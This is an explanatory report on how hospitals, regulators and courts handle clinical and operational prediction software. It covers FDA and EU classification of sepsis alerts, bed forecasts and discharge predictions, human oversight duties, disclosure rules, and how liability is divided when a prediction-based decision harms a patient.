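**Response time** should depend on how soon delay could do harm. Kaiser allows three hours to respond to a warning about the next 12 hours, which would be far too long for a patient who is already struggling to breathe. The document also needs to name a second person with authority to respond, because a time limit can't prevent a delay if the first doctor is in an operating theatre and nobody else is allowed to act.

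Software and the networks that feed it can fail, so staff need a fallback. For *Using AI to Predict Patients' Length of Stay* (2024), Lundsten, Jacobsson and colleagues interviewed 20 staff at a Swedish hospital about a proposed tool for the recovery unit, where patients go after surgery. An experienced nurse manager did most of the planning for the unit's 22 places with pen and paper, and one nurse said that things ran less smoothly when the manager was away. Staff welcomed the idea of software but wanted to still be able to plan manually.

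A fallback that depends on one experienced person is fragile, so several people should practise a simple method, such as starting from the usual admissions for that time of day and phoning the emergency department every two hours. The document should state who declares the tool out of use, and that staff must not treat a missing score as a low one.

Each override should be reviewed by someone other than the person who made it, who can see what happened afterwards. Kaiser has a standing oversight committee for its programme. For bed reservations, the reviewer can compare the predictions with the number of patients admitted. Suppose the bed manager declines to reserve beds for 50 patients with an 80% chance of admission. If doctors later admit 40 of them, the predictions were right and his overrides added nothing. If they admit only 20, he probably had information that the tool did not use,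 and the reviewer should find out what it was.

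## Where the law separates clinical from administrative software

A hospital can decide who acts on a prediction, but the law limits which tools companies may sell to hospitals and, in a few cases, who may make the decision. American device law comes closest to distinguishing advisory from operational use. It classifies software by what its maker intends it to do, which may differ from how hospital staff use it.

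### Two exclusions in the American statute

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require a company to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including administrative software and software that advises clinicians (section 520(o)(1) of the Act, 21 U.S.C. 360j(o)(1)).

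Paragraph (A) excludes software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". Its examples include appointment schedules, business analytics, admissions, information about patient populations and population health management. According to FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), the agency had never regarded most of these functions as devices.

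Paragraph (E) excludes software that advises clinicians, but only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
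4. Its purpose includes "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Administrative software does not have to meet any of these criteria. It can use any data, give no explanation and send its output to anyone.

FDA also has less power to intervene later with administrative software. If it finds that clinical decision support is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, it can bring the software back under device law after publishing its evidence and allowing at least 30 days for comment. The statute grants this power for software under paragraphs (C), (D) and (E), but not (A). A footnote in FDA's 2019 guidance includes (A), but the statute takes precedence. FDA can still regulate any software that meets the criteria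 for the highest-risk class of device.

This gap matters for planning tools that choose between patients. The software that selected patients for extra nursing by predicting their medical costs could plausibly count as population health management. The statute also lists the analysis of past insurance claims to predict future use of care. If so, a company selling such a tool would have no duty under device law to explain it to doctors, even though predicting the wrong outcome could keep thousands of sick patients from being selected for extra nursing.

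Software that advises operational staff may also fail the third criterion, which requires that its users be health care professionals. FDA counts anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care. A bed manager who is still a registered nurse qualifies, even though the patient is not in her care, but an unlicensed coordinator does not. Software that identifies patients who need intensive care for unlicensed coordinators therefore cannot use the exclusion for clinical decision support. The company selling it would have to argue that choosing patients for intensive care is administration, which would be hard to defend.

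### The guidance of January 2026

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. FDA issued it on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance isn't binding on FDA or companies, but companies can use it to judge which products the agency is likely to act against.

To allow independent review, FDA recommends that a company state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. FDA considers software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to fail the fourth criterion, because a clinician with no time to read the information can make little use of it. In 2022, FDA also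 counted urgency against software under the third criterion, but it no longer does.

FDA bases this on automation bias, which it says includes failing to act because nothing prompted the user. It also says the bias increases in urgent situations. The evidence for this increase is mixed, since time pressure did not make the pathology experts described earlier abandon correct estimates more often. But a clinician with no time cannot review anything, so it is reasonable to treat time as a minimum requirement. The statute gives FDA some support, because the agency must consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the software's basis before it can bring the software back under device law.

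The most important change concerns software that gives only one answer. The 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single, specific output instead of a list of options. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that FDA has removed this language. FDA still says that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. The software is still legally a device, and FDA could change its policy without Congress's approval.

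In one of FDA's examples, software predicts a patient's risk of a future heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would not regulate this software unless it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, because the clinician would then have too little time to consider the basis of the prediction.

The 24-hour limit has exceptions. In a public question session that the FDA published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency official Aneesh Deoras said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours can meet the fourth criterion. He also said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that enforcement discretion covers software that gives a single risk score where that is clinically appropriate.

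### The case for and against the change

The old policy gave companies a reason to add options that nobody should choose. If only one antibiotic suits a patient, listing three is worse advice than naming that one. A risk prediction is normally a single number, such as 15%, so there are probably no sensible alternatives to list.

Critics also argued that FDA had gone beyond the law. In *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, the law firm King & Spalding objected that the 2022 version added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute. Critics including the current chairman of the Senate health committee thought the extra conditions held back useful products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA evidently had some sympathy with this view, since it described the new guidance as part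 of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (quoted in Danzis and Dworkin, *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*, 2026).

The main argument against the change is that the policy depends on whether only one option is clinically appropriate, which is often what the clinician needs help deciding. A company has to judge this before it sells the software, and FDA may never check that judgement. FDA Law Blog calls the change "a bit confusing", understandably, since FDA says both that a specific output fails the criterion and that it will often overlook the failure.

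The policy also leaves clinicians to catch more of the errors, though in the experiments described earlier they followed much of the wrong advice even when they saw explanations. The fourth criterion requires that a clinician be able to review a recommendation, but it does not require evidence that clinicians who review recommendations find the mistakes. FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's advice, but Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations on what such testing should show.

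FDA was right to drop its preference for lists, because a list can also contain wrong answers. In return, it could have asked for a test in which clinicians receive some deliberately wrong recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, which is accurate for urgent hospital alerts because FDA still regulates them.

### Classifying a sepsis alert

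Suppose software reads ward patients' records and messages a nurse when a patient may have sepsis. Its purpose is to detect disease in an individual, so it is not administrative support and has to meet all four criteria.

A prediction tool that uses vital signs may fail the first criterion for exemption from device regulation, which excludes software that analyzes a pattern of repeated measurements. FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs from separate clinical visits. Whether the tool meets the criterion could therefore depend on how often the hospital takes measurements.

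FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Such software fails the third and fourth criteria anyway, because its alert gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Enforcement discretion is not available, because it applies only to software that meets the other criteria.

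Other alerts can fall outside device regulation. FDA's examples of software that is not a device include a reminder that a patient with diabetes is due for a routine blood test, provided the clinician can review the basis for the reminder. But a company probably couldn't avoid regulation by removing the sepsis alarm and leaving the score on a dashboard, because clinicians would still use the score to make an urgent decision.

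### Classifying a bed forecast

A whole-hospital bed forecast may use the same heart rates and blood tests as the sepsis alert, but its maker intends it for planning capacity. The restriction on signals and patterns does not apply to administrative software. The statute mentions admissions and information about patient populations, though not bed forecasts by name. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, classes software for administrative support as "likely not a device".

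The answer could change if the company added a screen showing each patient's chance of admission to help the emergency physician decide whom to admit. Under section 520(o)(2), FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so it could regulate the physician's screen but not the forecast. It could still consider whether the forecast affected the screen's safety.

The FDA judges what a maker intends its software to do from labels, advertising and other evidence. The London software comes from a British hospital project, but its warning that individual predictions should not influence clinicians is the kind of evidence the FDA would consider. Such a warning would carry little weight if a company's sales staff promised customers better admission decisions.

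### Classifying a discharge prediction

A prediction that a patient will go home within 24 hours is the hardest of the three to classify, because hospitals use it for both clinical and administrative decisions. The table shows how its probable classification changes with the intended use.

| Intended use | Probable status in the United States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bed managers add up expected departures | Not a device | It supports planning |
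| Case managers book transport and home care | Not a device | A doctor still decides separately whether the patient is fit to leave |
| Doctors consider it when judging fitness to leave | Unclear | It depends on the data, the explanation and the time available |
| The software tells doctors to send a patient home today | Probably a device | It directs a decision about treatment |
| The software also warns that a patient is deteriorating | A device, for that function | It supports an urgent decision |

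Software that predicts discharge is the unclear case, and the first problem is whether it makes a recommendation at all. A company could say that its software only predicts when the hospital will discharge a patient, as the Boston researchers insisted about their models. But if the company sells the prediction as help in judging who is well enough to leave, FDA could reasonably treat it as advice about care. The guidance includes an example of software that suggests assessments to complete before discharge, but no example of software that predicts discharge.

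The software's inputs may also affect whether it meets the criteria. Blood results are clearly medical information, while the day of the week and the patient's postcode may improve a discharge prediction without having any accepted role in her care. FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of patient information, so software that relied on the postcode might fail the second criterion. Software that analysed hourly monitoring might fail the first.

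A single percentage that passed both tests could qualify for enforcement discretion. The doctor would usually have several hours to examine the patient, so the 24-hour period should not disqualify it. The company would still have to explain the basis for the prediction well enough for independent review, which would be difficult if the prediction depended on hundreds of variables.

Each function of a prediction tool needs to be classified separately as clinical or administrative. Hartford HealthCare's tool, for example, predicts discharge but also raises red alerts for patients at risk of intensive care or death. If a company sold a similar product, the red alerts would closely resemble the deterioration alerts that FDA regulates, even if case managers used the green discharge alerts only to book transport.

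### How European law treats the same tools

Whether the European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers a piece of software also depends on the maker's intended purpose. The regulation's definition of a medical purpose includes the prediction and prognosis of disease. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group says in its software guidance (MDCG 2019-11) that hospital information systems for admitting patients, scheduling appointments and billing are not devices. Another test in the guidance is whether the software processes data for the benefit of individual patients. Software that forecasts total bed demand does not, so it would normally fall outside the regulation.

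A sepsis alert is a medical device under EU law. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, and in class IIb or III if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or death. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in all these classes. The legal status of a discharge prediction is uncertain. A tool for booking ambulances is probably administrative, while one that helps a doctor judge whether hospital treatment can end looks more like a device.

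The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. This would include most sepsis alerts. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". That covers software that decides which patient in the emergency department a doctor sees first, but not a forecast of how many of those patients will need beds.

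A hospital could move software from one group to the other by changing its purpose. Suppose a charge nurse begins using the individual probabilities behind a bed forecast to decide which patients the doctors see first. If the hospital adopts this as the system's new purpose, the software may become a triage system. The Act treats anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk as its provider, so the company's duties would pass to the hospital.

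Staffing software can be high-risk because of its effect on employees. Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. A system that calculates only how many nurses a ward needs would probably fall outside this category, but one that assigns shifts using each nurse's attendance record might be covered. It is less clear whether matching shifts to nurses' qualifications counts as using a personal trait.

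Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, so monitoring by a human on the loop can satisfy it if that person can intervene in practice.

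Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for hospitals and other deployers of high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell employees before using it at work. Patients have a right to know when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. If a bed management system is high-risk, a bed manager who has to approve placements but cannot change them would lack the authority that Article 26 requires.

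These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in 2026. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Medical device law already applies, so a company cannot wait until 2028 to have a sepsis alert assessed.

European data protection law also applies now, and it depends more on the effect on the person than on the type of software. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. If a hospital's bed managers accept every software suggestion without checking it, a patient kept out of a suitable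 ward as a result could make the same argument against the hospital.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

In the United States, one federal rule required disclosure about predictive software whether or not it was a medical device. ONC (2024), the health department's office for health information technology, introduced the rule through its certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified record systems to avoid lower Medicare payments, so large suppliers have a strong reason to comply.

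The rule applied to predictive software that a developer supplied as part of a certified record. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers had to provide detailed "source attributes", often called a model card, including how they had trained and tested the model. The definition covered software that learned from past data to support a decision, whether or not the decision was clinical. A bed forecast supplied with the record could therefore need a model card even though it was not a device.

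In December 2025, the office proposed removing these requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals are the customers who would receive the information, so the association's position is significant evidence that at least some of them found it useful.

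The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, after the office published the final rule on 28 October, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The office cut 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned. But it removed all the source attributes for decision support, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that annual review requirements for AI also end, and that the health department estimates the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion.

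The loss is greatest for administrative software. To keep clinical software outside device law, a company still has to explain the basis for the software's recommendations, and a company that sells a device still has to satisfy FDA. A company selling a bed forecast has neither obligation. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have duties under customer contracts and anti-discrimination law. A hospital buying a forecast should therefore use the contract to require the information it needs, including calibration results from other hospitals and notice of any change to the model.

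### Discrimination and the problem of scheduling

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all American hospitals. A 2024 rule under that section covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decision-making. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

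In its commentary on the rule, the health department said that this provision does not cover tools for patient scheduling, billing, staffing and other administrative work that is separate from clinical decisions. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a hospital's health programmes. A clinic whose overbooking software makes Black patients wait longer therefore has no duty under this provision to look for the problem, although it may still be breaking the law. A violation would be harder to prove if nobody intended the difference in waiting times.

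The rule probably covers a tool that chooses patients for extra nursing, because the choice affects their care. But a hospital's duty to search for such tools is based on their inputs. The cost-predicting software did not use race, so a hospital that checked only whether race was an input would have missed the software's bias.

### Laws that reserve a decision or protect an override

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use software when reviewing requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

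The law doesn't stop software from approving care. It makes sense to treat approvals differently from denials, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment. Similar reasoning supports letting software call a nurse to a patient but not cancel a nurse's visit.

The requirement to consider the patient's history matters as much as the requirement for a licence, because a licensed reviewer can still reject a claim without reading the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, although Cigna disputed its account. California does not set a minimum review time, so a regulator would have to examine insurers' records to find out whether reviewers had read the patient's history.

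SB 1120 covers insurers and their contractors, but not a hospital's own decisions about beds. If an insurer's software recommends refusing to pay for a patient's place in a rehabilitation centre, a professional has to make the decision. The law does not apply when a hospital's software recommends moving a patient from a respiratory ward to a general one.

Texas and Illinois also passed related laws in 2025. Texas's SB 815 bars companies that review whether care is necessary from using automated systems to make an adverse decision, even in part. The state's SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois's HB 1806 prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates.

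These laws require a professional to take part, but that requirement alone doesn't protect one who disagrees with the software. A nurse may formally have the final decision and still expect criticism for every override. The EU's AI Act comes closer. Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard its output, and Article 26 requires the hospital to give that person the authority to do so. Neither article expressly prohibits the hospital from punishing staff for using that authority. To protect overrides, a law would need to prohibit retaliation for those made in good faith, while still letting the hospital correct staff who are often wrong.

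Texas's older "safe harbor" rules could apply whether or not software is involved. A nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can ask a committee of her peers to review it, and her employer may not punish her for asking. She could use the rules to challenge a dangerous assignment from a scheduling system. They would protect her job and licence but would not add staff to that shift.

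## Who answers when the decision is wrong

When a decision based on a prediction harms a patient, responsibility can mean four things. Authority is the power to make the decision. Professional duty is what clinicians owe their patients, and regulators can discipline clinicians who breach it. Legal liability is the obligation to pay compensation. Maintenance duty is the job of keeping the tool accurate and noticing when it no longer is.

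These can fall on different people, as two failures show. In the first, a tool gives the 74-year-old woman with shortness of breath a 15% chance of sepsis, her doctor decides against antibiotics and fluids, and she turns out to have sepsis. In the second, a forecast predicts 12 admissions for the evening, but 15 patients need beds, and a man on an understaffed ward deteriorates without anyone noticing in time.

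| Kind of responsibility | The sepsis score | The staffing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | The ward doctor | The staffing coordinator, within a budget that managers set |
| Professional duty to the patient | The doctor and the patient's nurse | The nurses on the shift |
| Legal liability | The doctor, and usually the doctor's employer | Mainly the hospital |
| Maintenance of the tool | The hospital's data team and the vendor | The hospital's data team and the vendor |

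In the second failure, the nurses owed the man a duty of care but had no say in how many nurses were on shift. Staff may not know how their hospital divides these responsibilities. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool is wrong.

### When a doctor follows or rejects a score

To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would do in similar circumstances. American courts traditionally looked to what doctors customarily do, though some now ask directly what is reasonable. English courts accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors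 supports, if it withstands logical analysis. Under any of these tests, a doctor can make a decision that turns out badly without being negligent.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies the standard of care to doctors who receive advice from AI. Under its analysis, a doctor's liability depends on whether the advice was correct, whether the doctor followed it, and whether it recommended standard care.

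| Advice | Doctor's response | Likely result | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows it | No injury | No |
| Correct | Rejects it | Injury | Yes, if the advice was standard care |
| Wrong | Follows it | Injury | Yes, if the advice was not standard care |
| Wrong | Rejects it | No injury | No |

On this analysis, a doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe from liability whatever the software recommends. As MedTech Dive reports, Price and colleagues thought this could lead doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, so patients would not benefit when the software was better than usual practice. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues also predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they held doctors liable for rejecting it.

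A risk score doesn't fit well into the table, because the woman's having sepsis doesn't by itself make a 15% prediction wrong. Her risk was below the 25% action threshold calculated for her earlier, so the decision was reasonable given what the doctor knew, although it would be wrong for 15 in 100 such patients. A court should ask whether the doctor responded reasonably to a 15% risk, including whether she ordered further tests and checked the patient again. A jury that knows the outcome may find it hard to judge the decision that way.

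Later scholarship has not settled the standard. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that using AI is not yet customary enough for a doctor to be negligent for not using it, but a doctor who has a recommendation could face a claim for following it when it is wrong or disregarding it when it is correct. *Explainability matters* (2025) suggests that following the machine looks legally safer.

Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* says that England has no body of case law applying negligence to medical AI. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which says that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Patient Safety Learning relays Health Service Journal figures showing that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, received eight complaints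 about doctors' use of AI in 2025, two of which led to investigations, and six in the first half of 2026. These numbers are small, and they do not show how many of the complaints involved prediction tools.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Because there are so few cases, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave American adults one of four versions of a story in which a cancer patient was harmed by her chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues,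 2026) repeated the experiment with data from 2023.

| AI recommendation | Doctor's response | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |

In both years, participants judged the doctor who rejected a recommendation for standard care most harshly. The penalty for rejecting it shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, though the two samples came from different survey panels. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, rejecting it did not protect the doctor. This contradicts the 2019 analysis, which implied that a doctor who stuck to standard care would be safe.

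Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctors were more lenient overall but also rated accepting standard advice (6.03) above rejecting it (5.31). Both experiments used the same story about a treatment recommendation, so they provide only indirect evidence about risk scores.

Two American studies of radiologists are closer to the problem of a missed alert. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 participants judged a hypothetical case of a radiologist who missed an abnormality and was sued by the patient. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed,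 and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The 50% fell to about a third when participants learned how often scans cleared by the AI were in fact abnormal.

A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, changed only the order of work. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who found no bleeding on a brain scan that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants were giving credit for an independent first opinion. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help the radiologist when the AI misses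 the abnormality.

None of these participants heard opposing experts or discussed the case with other jurors, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But lawyers settle claims partly based on what they expect a jury would do, and doctors may also try to predict this. If jurors punish a doctor more for rejecting a correct alert than for following a false one, the legally safest course is to treat more patients than the action threshold justifies. The hospital can reduce this pressure to overtreat by recording how often its alerts are wrong. A jury that knows that only one in eight flagged patients has sepsis may judge a doctor who rejected an alert more fairly.

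### When a forecast leads to too few nurses

An injured patient is unlikely to sue a staffing coordinator, because a hospital is usually liable for negligence by its employees in the course of their work. This rule is called vicarious liability. In the United States, it may not cover doctors who work at a hospital as independent contractors, but coordinators and bed managers are normally employees.

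A hospital can also be negligent itself. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old lost his leg after doctors put it in a plaster cast that cut off the circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could reasonably find that the nurses had not checked his leg often enough. Many American states now recognise such claims, often called corporate negligence, which can cover inadequate equipment, supervision and policies.

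English law is similar, and the courts have applied it to staff who are not clinicians. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give misleading information, whether or not the person giving it was a clinician. A hospital is therefore unlikely to escape a claim just because a coordinator rather than a nurse acted on the forecast.

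The man still has to prove that someone was negligent, and the forecast is little help to him. Suppose it covered the 40 patients from the earlier example, each with a 30% chance of admission. If every probability is right and the outcomes are independent, the total has about an 88% chance of falling between 8 and 16, and 15 or more patients will still need beds on about one evening in five. His lawyer therefore cannot show from one busy evening that the forecast was faulty. Months of forecasts that were consistently too low would be much better evidence.

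His stronger argument is about how the hospital used the forecast. If it staffed for the average of 12, it would have too few nurses on about 42% of evenings, even with a perfect forecast. That was a choice about how much risk to accept, and a court can ask whether a reasonable hospital would have made it.

Proving that the shortage caused the injury is harder still. Suppose 2% of patients like him suffer this injury on a fully staffed ward and 3% on an understaffed one. One in three of those injured on understaffed wards would then have escaped injury with enough nurses, so the chance that the shortage caused his injury is 33%. Courts normally require more than 50%. On statistics alone, all the injured patients would lose, including the third who were injured because of the shortage. A patient could win on statistics alone only if the shortage more than doubled the risk. Some American states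 allow a claim for a lost chance of recovery, but English courts generally do not. Specific evidence could change the result, such as a record showing that his nurse missed two sets of observations because she was with another patient.

In a claim against the vendor, the man would also have to show that a better forecast would have predicted the demand, that the coordinator would have called for another nurse, and that one would have come. At Hackensack, leaders could not find enough nurses on about 41% of days. If there was a 59% chance of finding a nurse and an 80% chance that the nurse would have prevented the injury, the combined chance is only 47%.

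Vendors have other protections. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, which makes it harder to apply strict liability for defective products, and contracts with hospitals often limit what the vendor must pay. *Explainability matters* adds that having a human user in control reduces the scope of the maker's liability. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely. The court would still have to decide what counts as a defect when a forecast's stated range included the actual result.

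### Elish's argument and the people nearest the failure

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

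In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then explained that software cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is measured, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. None of the scenarios took place in a hospital, where the user would often be a clinician and the victim a patient.

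Elish's argument applies quite well to a doctor who has 15 seconds per alert. In that time, she can look at a screen but not examine a patient, yet the record will show that she dismissed the alert. Mansi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 19 American doctors about a tool for recommending drugs for *It's still 100% on me* (2026), and found that unclear liability would lead the doctors to avoid the tool's advice. The standard of care is that of a doctor in similar circumstances, so a court can consider her workload, but only if she can prove what it was. Her employer or insurer will usually pay the compensation, but she bears the damage to her career. When American insurers make a payment on behalf of a named practitioner, they must report it to a national database, which hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there.

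The argument fits the bed manager less well. He cannot open a ward or add nurses, and his colleagues may blame him at the next morning's meeting, but most legal claims go to the hospital. The person most exposed in the staffing failure is the ward nurse who missed the observations. She had no part in the forecast or the staffing decision, but she was nearest the patient and could lose her licence.

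Clinicians can face severe consequences for mistakes made while the systems around them are failing, as an English case with no prediction tool shows. A six-year-old boy died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital in 2011. His doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, was a trainee covering for absent colleagues on a day when a computer failure delayed blood results. In 2015, a jury convicted her of manslaughter by gross negligence. The High Court ordered her removal from the medical register in 2018, and the Court of Appeal reversed that order later that year. She had made serious mistakes of her own, but she faced far heavier consequences than anyone responsible for the staffing or the computers.

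Defenders of a single decision-maker can reply that sharing responsibility can harm patients. If the doctor, hospital and vendor are each responsible for part of a decision, a family may spend years learning which of them to ask about it. A named doctor also has a reason to check the patient, and someone must have the authority to change the treatment overnight. These are good reasons to name a person for each decision, but they don't justify blaming that person for parts of the system she could not control. In England, for example, the organisation has the legal duty to tell patients about serious harm and apologise, so a family can get an explanation without first proving which employee was at fault.

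### Proposals for sharing responsibility

The American Medical Association's 2019 policy assigns liability to whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under the policy, an organisation that requires doctors to use a system, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, should bear the liability. Developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for failures and carry insurance for them. The association represents doctors, who would benefit from these rules, but tying liability to control is still reasonable. It would protect a doctor whose hospital gave her 15 seconds per alert. It offers less guidance on a bed forecast, where the hospital chooses the vendor, the staffing rule and the budget.

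The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. That is fair when the doctor has a real choice and time to make it. In the United Kingdom, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal disputes, has asked for a change in the law. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports the society's view that doctors should not automatically bear liability when a tool supplied by someone else contributes to harm. NHS Resolution says that clinicians who use AI still owe patients a duty of care, and that its indemnity schemes cover negligence claims under their usual terms. The schemes mainly determine who pays compensation, and do less to establish who was at fault.

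Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable. Suppose a patient is owed $100,000, and a bankrupt vendor bears 60% of the fault and the hospital 40%. If each pays only its own share, the patient receives $40,000. Under joint liability, she could recover the full $100,000 from the hospital. This protects patients and gives hospitals a reason to choose solvent vendors, but because the rule also covers users, it could make an individual doctor liable for the full amount.

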